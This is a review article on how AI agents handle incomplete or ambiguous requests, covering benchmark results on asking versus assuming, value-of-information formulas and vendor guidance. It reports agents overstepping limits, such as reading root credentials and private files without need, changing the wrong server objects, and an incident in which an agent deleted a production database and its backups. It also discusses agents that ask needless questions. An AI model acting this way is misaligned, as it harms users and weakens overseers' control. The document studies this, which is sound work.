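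Stating an assumption didn't keep scores from falling. In three of the four types of altered request, scores fell further in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the larger gaps and overlook those where the obvious guess is right. Their scoring also doesn't count the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see and correct it.

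The sorting groups together some of the different reasons agents stay silent. It uses both the agent's reasoning and its final answer, so it could count an assumption as stated even if the user never saw it. The agents also had no instructions about unclear requests, and the public version of DR Tulu can't hold a follow-up conversation, so its near-zero rate of questions may partly reflect how its developers built it.

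### Which experiments can tell the causes apart?

| | Could the agent ask? | Other evidence of noticing | What silence could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Hidden setting | The prompt didn't mention it | None | Any of the three causes |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, detection | Yes | None | Not noticing, or assuming silently |
| Tao and colleagues | Yes | Number of searches | Not noticing, or assuming silently |
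| Wen and colleagues | The prompt didn't mention it | Reasoning and final answer | Mostly not noticing, or no way to ask |
| Stoisser and colleagues | In some runs | Reasoning and final answer | Depends on the agent and the gap |

Only Stoisser and colleagues tested the same gaps with and without a chance to ask and also read the agents' reasoning. Their results show fairly clearly that Gemini 3 Flash often noticed when a target was unclear, asked about it when it could, and otherwise made an assumption without inviting correction. The results for GPT-5.4 and unclear scoring are not as clear, because the cautious prompt may have suppressed questions it would otherwise have asked. Reading the reasoning can also miss gaps that an agent noticed but didn't write down.

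### Are shortened requests like real ones?

Researchers deliberately created nearly all of these gaps, and people may leave out different things in real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real ones that annotators had marked as underspecified. The real issues contained more code, error messages, links and instructions for reproducing the problem, as well as half-finished thoughts. The median shortened issue kept only 3% of the specific things that the original named.

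Some real issues are just as vague. One from SymPy, a mathematics library, contains only a request for "ASCII printing for Singularity Functions". But real issues more often include concrete details, such as function names and error messages, which may make them look more complete than they are. If so, their gaps are harder to notice, and the experiment's detection scores are more likely too high than too low. Results from research agents also suggest that gaps are harder to notice when some details remain. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs when a request lacked all its details, but in at most 2% when it lacked only its scope.

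The gains from asking may also be overstated, because a request with less detail leaves more for the user to supply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't run agents on the real underspecified issues because nobody had written complete versions for a simulated user to answer from.

Wen and colleagues made more realistic underspecified requests by starting from real ones. Three junior researchers used DR Tulu for two weeks and rewrote their questions whenever the answer wasn't what they wanted. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked, most often about scope. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the final questions and asked GPT-4o to tell the results from the researchers' own first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. So GPT-4o could barely distinguish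 the artificial versions from real first attempts, though the questions came from only three people.

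## What does missing information cost, and how much do questions recover?

In the largest experiment on this question, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when the request was complete, 19.4% when context was missing, 12.5% when the goal was missing, and none when constraints were missing. Answers to the agents' questions would have recovered an estimated 38% of the loss from missing goals, but only 4% of the loss from missing constraints, because agents rarely asked anything when only constraints were missing. In experiments where a simulated user answers their questions, agents have recovered from none to all of the loss, depending largely on how much they ask.

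### What fails when each part is missing

These figures come from AM-Bench, whose 48 tasks each have one complete version and six with different kinds of gap. Huang and colleagues ran every version three times with each pairing of five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, and GLM-5.3) and four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Agents had five minutes per run. They could ask questions, but nobody answered them.

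A run counts as a success only if the agent finished the task and met every constraint in the complete version. The last column gives the average number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
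| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

When the goal was missing, agents mostly followed the rules and left the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, where 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended this way. In 55 of those 112 runs, the agent had asked for the missing information, so stopping was reasonable.

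Agents given ambiguous requests spent their effort searching. In one task, the complete request names the authoritative source for a sales report, while the ambiguous request mentions only "available task sources". Agents given ambiguous requests used 69% more tokens than those given complete requests and succeeded about a third as often.

When requests left out constraints, the completion rate was half a point higher than with complete requests, but every agent that finished had broken at least one rule. A user who checks only whether the work is done won't notice the effect of a missing constraint, though they will usually notice that of a missing goal.

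Success on complete requests also poorly predicted success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete information, at about 84% and 82%, but the lowest average rates across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 82% on complete requests and had the highest average on incomplete ones, at 24.8%.

### Estimating what answers would have added

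Because nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if someone had. For each run, let C be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. Let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let F be the success rate of the same model and harness over three runs of the complete version of the task. If the agent didn't ask, its result stays the same. If it did, F replaces J. The estimated gain is therefore

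gain = average of C × (F − J).

Suppose an agent succeeds in two of three runs when a request is complete, so F is 0.67. It then gets five runs with an incomplete request. In two of these runs it asks a question and fails, and each adds 0.67. In another it asks but succeeds anyway, which adds 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, because the agent doesn't always succeed even with full information. It doesn't ask in the other two, so they add nothing. The total is 1.0, and dividing by five gives a gain of 20 percentage points.

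| Request | Runs with a question | Estimated gain in success | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 6.6 points | 13% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 24.1 points | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 6.6 points | 14% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 9.6 points | 17% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 3.1 points | 7% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 3.2 points | 4% |

The gain is small for missing constraints because agents asked a question in only 4.9% of those runs. Among the runs that did include a question, full information would have raised the success rate by about 65 points when constraints were missing and 75 points when the goal was missing. Multiplying 65 points by 4.9% gives a gain of 3.2 points for missing constraints. If every run had included a question, the same formula would give a gain of 76.5 points.

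Even 3.2 points is probably too high. The formula assumes that one question recovers everything the request left out, and that the agent then works as if it had known all of it from the start. It also leaves out anything the agent did before asking, so it doesn't count the violation when an agent opens a forbidden file and then asks for permission.

This seems to matter a lot for missing constraints. Under the same formula, full information would raise compliance by 4.7 points. Only 4.9% of runs included a question, so at least nine in ten of the agents that asked must have broken a rule at some point in the run. Some may have done so after asking, when no answer came, and a quick reply could have prevented those violations.

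### One harness that asks more

Agents asked questions on incomplete requests at an average rate of 26.6% with NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Answering these questions raises NullClaw's estimated success rate from 19.9% to 36.0% and Codex's from 22.2% to 29.6%, which puts NullClaw ahead.

The earlier finding that question rates vary more between harnesses than between models depends almost entirely on NullClaw. Without NullClaw, the models differ more than the harnesses do. NullClaw's effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% with NullClaw and 19.4% with OpenClaw. So a developer can't assume that a harness that leads one model to ask questions will do the same with another.

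Some of NullClaw's extra questions may also be a nuisance. Even when the request was complete, it asked questions about six percentage points more often than the other harnesses.

### Is it fair to fail an agent for breaking an unstated rule?

The AM-Bench tasks strengthen the objection that agents fail for breaking rules nobody gave them. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private information and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warnings. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing. An agent that opens the validation packet is doing roughly what this request suggests.

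The success rate of zero is therefore partly a result of how Huang and colleagues built the tasks. It doesn't mean that agents ignore rules, since the same agents complied 98.7% of the time when requests were complete.

The zero does show that agents didn't avoid sensitive material on their own initiative. Huang and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness on different versions of 33 tasks, with the restricted tools available in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with complete requests, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing ones. It didn't need the data, since it usually finished the tasks without it when the requests were complete. In a task about creating a storage bucket, it read a packet of root credentials in all three runs with missing constraints. A careful contractor might have asked before opening that packet, even without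 a rule against doing so.

A rule the user doesn't state therefore has little effect on what the agent does. Huang and colleagues advise users who are short of time to state constraints first, because agents are unlikely to ask about them and users won't be able to tell from the finished work that one was missed.

### Acting on the wrong server

Fault is easier to assign when an agent can see that a request has several possible meanings and acts on one anyway. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 server-administration tasks such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. Mistakes in such work can be hard to undo. In a 2026 incident the paper cites, an agent reportedly working on a test environment at PocketOS, a car-rental software company, deleted the production database and its backups.

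Each task has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly the request states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would affect an isolated system or a shared one (two levels). The vaguest requests use phrases such as "the old one" when several items fit. Agents ran in isolated copies of the systems without having to ask for approval, and a script compared the state before and after each run.

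In 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and harness, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% is higher because it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

Unclear targets caused the most damage. In runs where the agent acted, it affected the wrong object 9.6% of the time when the request named the target exactly, and 75.1% of the time when several objects fitted the description. Yet agents acted almost as often when the target was unclear (about 60% of runs) as when it was named exactly (71%). They also acted about as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems compared with 65.5% on isolated systems.

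These agents had better grounds for asking than the agents in the meeting task, because they could list the candidates and ask which one the user meant, and some did. They asked more often when the target was less certain, but not when the system was more important. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can ask a specific question about a vague target, but can't tell which fact is missing just from knowing that an action is dangerous.

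The harness affected how often Codex-5.1-mini asked questions much more than it affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode, and DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7% of its runs in OpenCode. Two of these three models are small and inexpensive, so the results may not carry over to leading agents. Even when the request named its target exactly, agents that acted went further than necessary in 31.4% of runs, so unclear targets don't explain all of the overstepping.

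### What happens when someone answers

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of answering agents' questions on 285 incomplete requests. A language model marked the pieces of information in requests from three existing benchmarks, and the researchers deleted one or two pieces at a time. They then ran agents on the shortened requests to see whether the missing information mattered. The final set includes requests that agents always failed, some that they sometimes failed, and some that they completed anyway. A simulated user answered questions about the deleted information and told agents to use their own judgment about everything else.

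One hundred of the requests came from MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that agents solve by calling external tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of them after the deletions and 78% when it could also ask questions. Across the five models tested, asking questions recovered 43% to 67% of the loss.

The losses are somewhat overstated. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts, so those models started at 100% by design. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, so the models would have failed a few tasks on another try even with complete requests. Agents had also always failed half of the MCP-Atlas requests after the deletion, so the size of the loss partly depends on the mix of requests the researchers chose.

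On 100 coding requests from SWE-bench Pro, results depended heavily on whether the model asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. The other three models asked in at most 12% of runs, and their success rates changed by between −1 and +4 points. Gains were also small (4 to 7 points) on a set of office tasks that agents often failed even with complete information.

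More questions brought smaller and smaller returns. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in intermediate goals met |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if necessary | 124 | 16.7 points |
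| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 62 questions between the top two rows came with 6.6 more points, and the next 80 questions with only 2.3.

Recovery rates were much lower on HiL-Bench, the benchmark from the previous section in which agents missed many gaps even with a question tool. According to *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a version of the benchmark's paper with slightly different figures, each of the 300 tasks qualified only if the screening models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the missing information. Because of this selection, the near-total failure without questions doesn't show how much missing information usually lowers success rates.

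Questions recovered 6% to 42% of the loss on database queries, depending on the model, and 3% to 17% on coding tasks. The tool returned the exact missing detail if a question matched one of the recorded gaps. Otherwise it replied only that the question was irrelevant, as it did for many questions. Claude Opus 4.6's questions matched a gap 62% of the time on database tasks but only 28% on coding tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest match rate on coding tasks, at 69%, but asked about only a quarter of the gaps.

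In SWE-Clar, the set of 100 software projects based on freelance jobs, Li and colleagues instructed agents to question a simulated client about important details before they started coding. They also ran two of the nine models without a client and with the complete requirements:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Projects passing every test, no client | 6% | 5% |
| Projects passing every test, after questions | 49% | 39% |
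| Projects passing every test, complete requirements | 75% | 71% |
| Share of the loss recovered | 62% | 52% |
| Share recovered, counting single requirements | 81% | 76% |

The last row is higher because a project fails if the agent gets even one requirement wrong. Agents often stopped asking questions early. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. Agents must have inferred much of the rest from partial answers and the project files, since even the weakest model met 78% of all requirements. Li and colleagues recorded 4,418 questions to the client. If these all come from the nine-model comparison, that is about five per project, which seems a small burden on the client for a job worth at least $4,000.

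Letting agents keep asking questions while they coded made the results worse. Luna completed 26% of projects instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash 13% instead of 39%. Both also explained the requirements less accurately afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. Agents may still need to ask midway, because some gaps in HiL-Bench come to light only after the work has begun. But the results suggest that an agent should settle what it can before writing code, and that a late answer is useful only if the agent revises the work it has already done.

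### Why the recovery rates differ so much

| Experiment | Complete request | Incomplete, no answers | Incomplete, with answers | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Bench, goal missing | 76.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% (estimate) | 38% |
| AM-Bench, context missing | 76.5% | 19.4% | 29.1% (estimate) | 17% |
| AM-Bench, constraints missing | 76.5% | 0% | 3.2% (estimate) | 4% |
| LHAW, tool use | 87–100% | 39–47% | 65–78% | 43–67% |
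| LHAW, coding | 87–96% | 69–79% | 72–91% | None to all |
| HiL-Bench, databases | 86–91% | Near 0% | 5–38% | 6–42% |
| HiL-Bench, coding | 64–88% | Near 0% | 2–12% | 3–17% |
| SWE-Clar | 71–75% | 5–6% | 39–49% | 52–62% |

LHAW and HiL-Bench count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while AM-Bench and SWE-Clar score single attempts, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. The shares are better for comparison, and two features of the experiments explain much of the variation.

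How much of the loss agents recover depends partly on how strongly the experiment pushes them to ask questions. In SWE-Clar, agents were told to question the client and recovered more than half of the loss. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw large gains when they required agents to ask questions about shortened software issues. In AM-Bench, most agents asked nothing, so most of the loss remained.

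Success rates also depend on how many gaps an agent has to fill. AM-Bench requests mainly have one kind of gap and LHAW requests lack one or two pieces of information, but an agent has to fill three to five gaps to pass a HiL-Bench task. If an agent had a 62% chance of filling each of four gaps, independent of the others, it would fill all four in only about 15% of attempts. An agent can therefore ask a fair number of good questions and still have a low success rate on HiL-Bench.

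The experiments appear to disagree about constraints, but they use the word differently. In LHAW's tool-use tasks, questions recovered more when a constraint was missing (29 to 45 points) than when the goal was (23 to 33 points). LHAW uses the word for any rule or threshold that the work depends on. In its example, an agent asked to "list top customers" doesn't know whether "top" means revenue or number of orders, and it can't produce the right list without finding out. The constraints in AM-Bench are mostly limits on access, and an agent can finish without encountering one. An agent seems more likely to ask about information it needs to produce a result than about a limit it can cross without noticing.

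Vague wording can also be worse than none. In AM-Bench, agents with an ambiguous goal did better than agents with no goal when nobody answered their questions. When questions were answered, agents with no goal did better, with an estimated success rate of 36.6% compared with 31.6%, because they asked more than twice as often. Pu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced details with phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. Agents often made a confident wrong guess about what the phrase meant, whereas a deletion sometimes made the gap easier to notice.

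### Simulated users may make questions look too useful

Simulated users in these experiments know the answer to every important question, because the researchers started from a complete request and removed parts of it. A real developer who says "add pagination" may not have decided between numbered pages and infinite scroll, and may not know the address of the service that counts the results. They may also be in a meeting and unable to answer for two hours. None of these experiments counts the wait against the agent, and even LHAW's "very busy" user answers at once.

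Simulated users also behave more helpfully than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and pushed back less when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, assistants also appear to perform substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations than with ordinary ones.

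However, the effect on success rates varies and doesn't always favor the agent. Zhou and colleagues compared success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. Rates with GPT-4o as the simulated user differed from rates with people by about 10 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the 8-point difference between groups of people. With the worst simulator in their main comparison, the difference was 22 points. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult customer-service tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the simulator moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Neither study tested coding agents.

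Wrong answers seem to be a smaller problem. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that operate everyday apps, reports 4 incorrect replies among the 312 its researchers reviewed. SWE-Clar's replies needed more correction. A second model reviewed all 4,418 drafts and sent back 561, of which about 300, or roughly 7% of all drafts, were wrong. Most real clients don't have a reviewer, so SWE-Clar's agents probably got more reliable answers than a freelancer would.

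Agents can also ask poor questions or misuse the answers. *AppWorld-UL* describes agents that asked questions too vague for the user to help with, and others that got a correct reply but broke an earlier requirement while acting on it. In SWE-Clar, agents gave wrong explanations of 3% to 6% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. AM-Bench's formula leaves out these failures because it assumes that an agent makes full use of every answer.

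Simulated users can make questions look less useful in one respect, because they volunteer so little information. HiL-Bench's tool rejects any question that doesn't match a recorded gap, and Li and colleagues told their simulated client not to volunteer unrelated requirements. A real developer who hears "Should I store the page size in the database?" might answer "Yes, but check with me before you change the database." That reply would reveal a constraint the agent hadn't asked about, and constraints are the kind of missing information that agents' own questions recover least.

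## When should an agent ask, look for the answer, assume or stop?

An agent should ask when guessing would, on average, cause the user more trouble than answering the question. It should usually carry on without asking if it can look up the answer or if the user could easily correct a wrong guess. If a mistake would be very serious and nobody is available to answer, it should stop. The agent needs a realistic estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, but that won't help with gaps in its understanding that it hasn't noticed.

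### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent has settled on a best reading of a request, such as numbered pages for "add pagination". Let p be the chance that this reading is right, V the value to the user of having the intended task done, and L the loss if the agent does the wrong task. Assume that the agent could do either task well. If it starts without asking, the user gets, on average,

pV − (1 − p)L.

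Asking costs c, which covers the user's time and any delay. With probability r, the answer settles the matter and the agent does the intended task. Otherwise the agent knows no more than before and acts on its best reading. The average result of asking is therefore

rV + (1 − r)[pV − (1 − p)L] − c.

Subtracting the first result from the second leaves r(1 − p)(V + L) − c, so asking pays when

r(1 − p)(V + L) > c.

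V and L both appear because, after a wrong guess, the user doesn't get the feature they wanted and also has to deal with one they didn't want.

Suppose the right kind of pagination saves the developer 60 minutes, and the wrong kind takes 90 minutes to discover and undo. A wrong choice then leaves the developer 150 minutes worse off than a right one. Answering a question takes 10 minutes, including the time to get back to other work, and the answer always settles the matter. If the agent has an 80% chance of being right, asking saves an average of 0.2 × 150 = 30 minutes, which is more than the 10 minutes needed to answer, so the agent should ask. At 95%, asking saves only 7.5 minutes, so the agent should go ahead.

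If an agent is 95% sure it has understood the task but the true probability is 80%, it will fail to ask when it should, and the developer will lose 20 minutes on average. Coding agents have often overestimated their chances of success by more than 15 percentage points, although those estimates reflect the agent's ability to do the task as well as its understanding of what the developer wants.

Now suppose the wrong reading would destroy data that takes 2,000 minutes to restore. At 95% confidence, the question is worth 0.05 × 2,060 = 103 minutes, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure. The overconfident agent would ask here too. High stakes therefore protect somewhat against overconfidence, as long as the agent recognizes them.

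The formula compares asking with acting, but an agent can also do nothing, which is worth zero. Acting is better than doing nothing only when p is above L / (V + L), which is 60% in the first example and about 97% in the second. In the second example, an agent that is 95% sure and has nobody to ask should leave the data alone, because going ahead would lose the user 43 minutes on average.

### Letting a model do the sums

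Real requests can have many readings, and the agent has to estimate these numbers itself. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models make the estimates. For each question it might ask, the model predicts the possible answers and how likely they are, then estimates how much each answer would improve its choice of action. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question has a positive net gain. The formula above is a simple case of this calculation.

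Dong and colleagues tried the value-of-information method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand. One alternative kept asking questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. In a test that mixed animal guesses worth 1 point with diagnoses worth 10, the value-of-information method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold.

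The formula may explain why a fixed threshold does worse. An agent should stop asking at about 93% confidence in the first pagination example and 99.5% in the data-loss example. An agent with a single threshold will ask too many questions about animals or too few about illnesses.

A question can also teach the agent a lot about the user and still be useless, because the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, raise this objection to methods that pick the question that reduces uncertainty most. Their method, REVOIR, estimates how the answer would affect the finished task. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.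 It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

REVOIR allows for users who correct the agent after seeing what it did. If the developer can spot the wrong pagination at once and have it redone, the agent can find out what they want by making a first attempt. Suppose a wrong first attempt wastes only 20 minutes in total. That figure replaces V + L, and at p = 80% a question is worth just 4 minutes, so the agent should build something and show it. In a question-answering test where users could correct answers, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first.

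Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well in the same study. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the models' reasoning effort, the models generally asked fewer questions, so giving an agent more time to think doesn't ensure that it will ask when it should.

### Other ways to respond

Asking is only one of the things an agent can do about an underspecified request.

| Response | When it makes sense | Pagination example |
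|---|---|---|
| Search the available material | The answer is probably written down somewhere the agent may look | Find the address of the service that counts results |
| Ask the user | Only the user knows, and a wrong guess would be costly | "Numbered pages or infinite scroll?" |
| State an assumption and proceed | One reading is likely, and the user can correct it cheaply | "I'll show 20 results per page unless you'd like a different number" |
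| Do the reversible part first | The costly step comes later, or the user is away | Build the feature in a separate copy of the project |
| Offer alternatives | There are a few readings, each cheap to produce | Build a rough version of both designs |
| Decline or stop | A guess would do more harm than good, and nobody can answer | Leave the live database alone and report why |

Searching usually comes first because it takes little of the user's time. In a post on building trustworthy agents, Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Searching won't reveal which design the developer has in mind if they never wrote it down. It can also break a constraint, as it did when the AM-Bench agent read a packet of root credentials while looking for useful information.

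Stating an assumption takes less of the developer's time than asking a question, but is less likely to get an answer. Suppose the developer takes half a minute to read "I'll use numbered pages" and notices a wrong guess half the time, early enough to avoid all the time it would waste. At p = 95%, the sentence saves an expected 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 minutes, several times as long as it takes to read, even though a full question wasn't worth asking. But if the agent puts the sentence at the end of a long final summary, the developer is less likely to see it and the agent has already done the work.

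Doing the reversible part first reduces L. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional messages. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the messages instead of deleting them. In the data-loss example, an agent 95% sure of its reading would no longer need to ask if a backup cut the loss from 2,000 minutes to 90. The backup has to be out of the agent's reach, though. In the PocketOS incident, the agent reportedly deleted the backups along with the database.

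Offering alternatives works well when a developer needs to see two designs before choosing between them. Faster and cheaper agents have made this more practical, but the developer still has to compare the versions, so it works badly with more than two or three.

If the user is away, c includes the effect of the delay. Suppose waiting until morning is as bad for the developer as losing 40 minutes. At p = 80%, the ordinary pagination question is worth 30 minutes, so the agent should state its assumption and build the feature overnight. With data at risk, the same question is worth 412 minutes, so the agent should wait for the answer and can work in the meantime on anything that doesn't depend on it.

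### When to ask during a long task

A question is usually least disruptive after the agent has looked through the project files and before it has changed anything. At that point, the user has just sent the request and may still be at the keyboard. The agent can also skip questions that the files answer, as the Claude Sonnet models did when they explored the code before asking.

An agent that asks a question after starting work interrupts the user, and a surprising answer means redoing work. In SWE-Clar, agents that could keep asking while they coded completed far fewer projects than those that asked everything first.

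Asking several questions together also saves the user time. If seven of the ten minutes in the example go on switching between tasks and three on the answer, three separate questions take 30 minutes and one message with all three takes 16. OpenAI's 2025 guidance was to ask and continue with preliminary work at the same time where possible. For pagination, the agent could use the wait to write the code that fetches results in batches, which both designs need.

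Some gaps only appear during the work, so an agent may also need to pause just before a step it can't undo. If the user will be away by then, they can agree on limits at the start. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks for a business trip to London with everything booked through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent lists its plan, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing, and asks for corrections. The user can settle the expensive decisions in one reply and then let the agent work alone.

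### The case for fewer questions

Asking about everything can take more time than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose an agent gets 100 pagination requests and would be right on 95% of them without asking. Asking every time takes 1,000 minutes of the developer's time and prevents five mistakes that would each waste 150 minutes, or 750 minutes in total. The developer would be better off with an agent that never asked. If the agent would be right only 80% of the time, asking every time still takes 1,000 minutes but saves 3,000.

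This calculation treats each question as equally likely to get a careful answer, but people can become less careful when asked repeatedly. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts, which was one reason it introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code to let them approve a whole plan at once. OpenAI's 2025 Spec also warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. If an agent has already asked nine unimportant questions, the user may carelessly approve a tenth request to delete a database.

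Users also delegate so that they don't have to think about every detail. A developer may not care whether a page shows 20 results or 25, and asking makes them decide something they wanted to leave to the agent. As Anthropic puts it, an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

Some users don't yet know what they want. If the developer has never thought about page links versus infinite scroll, they may answer "not sure" or make a choice they later regret. With r = 0.3 and p = 80%, the question is worth 9 minutes, which is no longer enough to justify asking it. A quick draft may help these users more, since people in the Stanford study of Claude conversations often worked out what they wanted by seeing a wrong attempt.

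These are good reasons to choose questions carefully, but they don't justify how rarely most agents ask when a goal or constraint is missing. The few agents that ask about nearly every request need to get better at recognizing incomplete ones.

### What developers tell their agents to do

OpenAI's 2025 Spec contained a rule much like the formula. The model was to weigh the harm a mistake could cause against the user's time and the delay involved in asking. It was typically to attempt the request and mention what information would have helped, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the task was too unclear.

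OpenAI gave examples of when the model should assume and when it should ask. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and note that it can cover a different Rochester. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model should ask which team they mean, unless it already has information about which one they support. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask about the tone and shared memories, since a generic card wouldn't be much use.

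In a fourth example, a developer asks the model to translate some code into JavaScript and return only the code. The model should assume one common environment and name it in a code comment, rather than ask where the code will run. This makes sense if another program will read the output, because that program can't answer a question, so r is zero.

OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The update adds guidance on using memories, earlier conversations and other context. The German news article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly, the model should disclose its assumption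 or ask instead of deciding silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Preferences that the model infers from context must not override explicit instructions.

Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the two versions similar overall. One change is that the rule about controlling side effects is now a default that users can explicitly override, whereas before they couldn't change it. Mowshowitz regrets this but notes that it may make no practical difference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects.

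Mowshowitz also criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach anything about difficult cases. The bank-details example seems open to the same criticism. The loss could be the whole payment, changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, and checking takes a minute, so the agent should ask under almost any sensible rule. A harder case would be a supplier whose bill is 15% higher than usual.

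Anthropic's guidance leans more towards pausing. According to its post on trustworthy agents, the constitution that shapes Claude's training favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. But the post also warns against pausing too often, and OpenAI's 2025 Spec called for caution wherever a misunderstanding could have irreversible consequences. The two companies probably differ most on low-stakes tasks with easily corrected mistakes, where OpenAI's default was to make an attempt.

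One of Anthropic's own examples shows how much this leaves to judgment. Claude is filing receipts from a business trip, and the company's system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it might ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If Claude already has permission to read the drive, looking up the policy takes almost no effort and harms nobody, so under the formula it should search without asking. If its access is in doubt, asking is reasonable.

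These documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, according to Newsroom America. Developers who build on a model can also add instructions, such as telling an agent to keep going despite uncertainty because nobody will be there to answer. Such instructions can have a large effect, as changing the description of the user did in LHAW.

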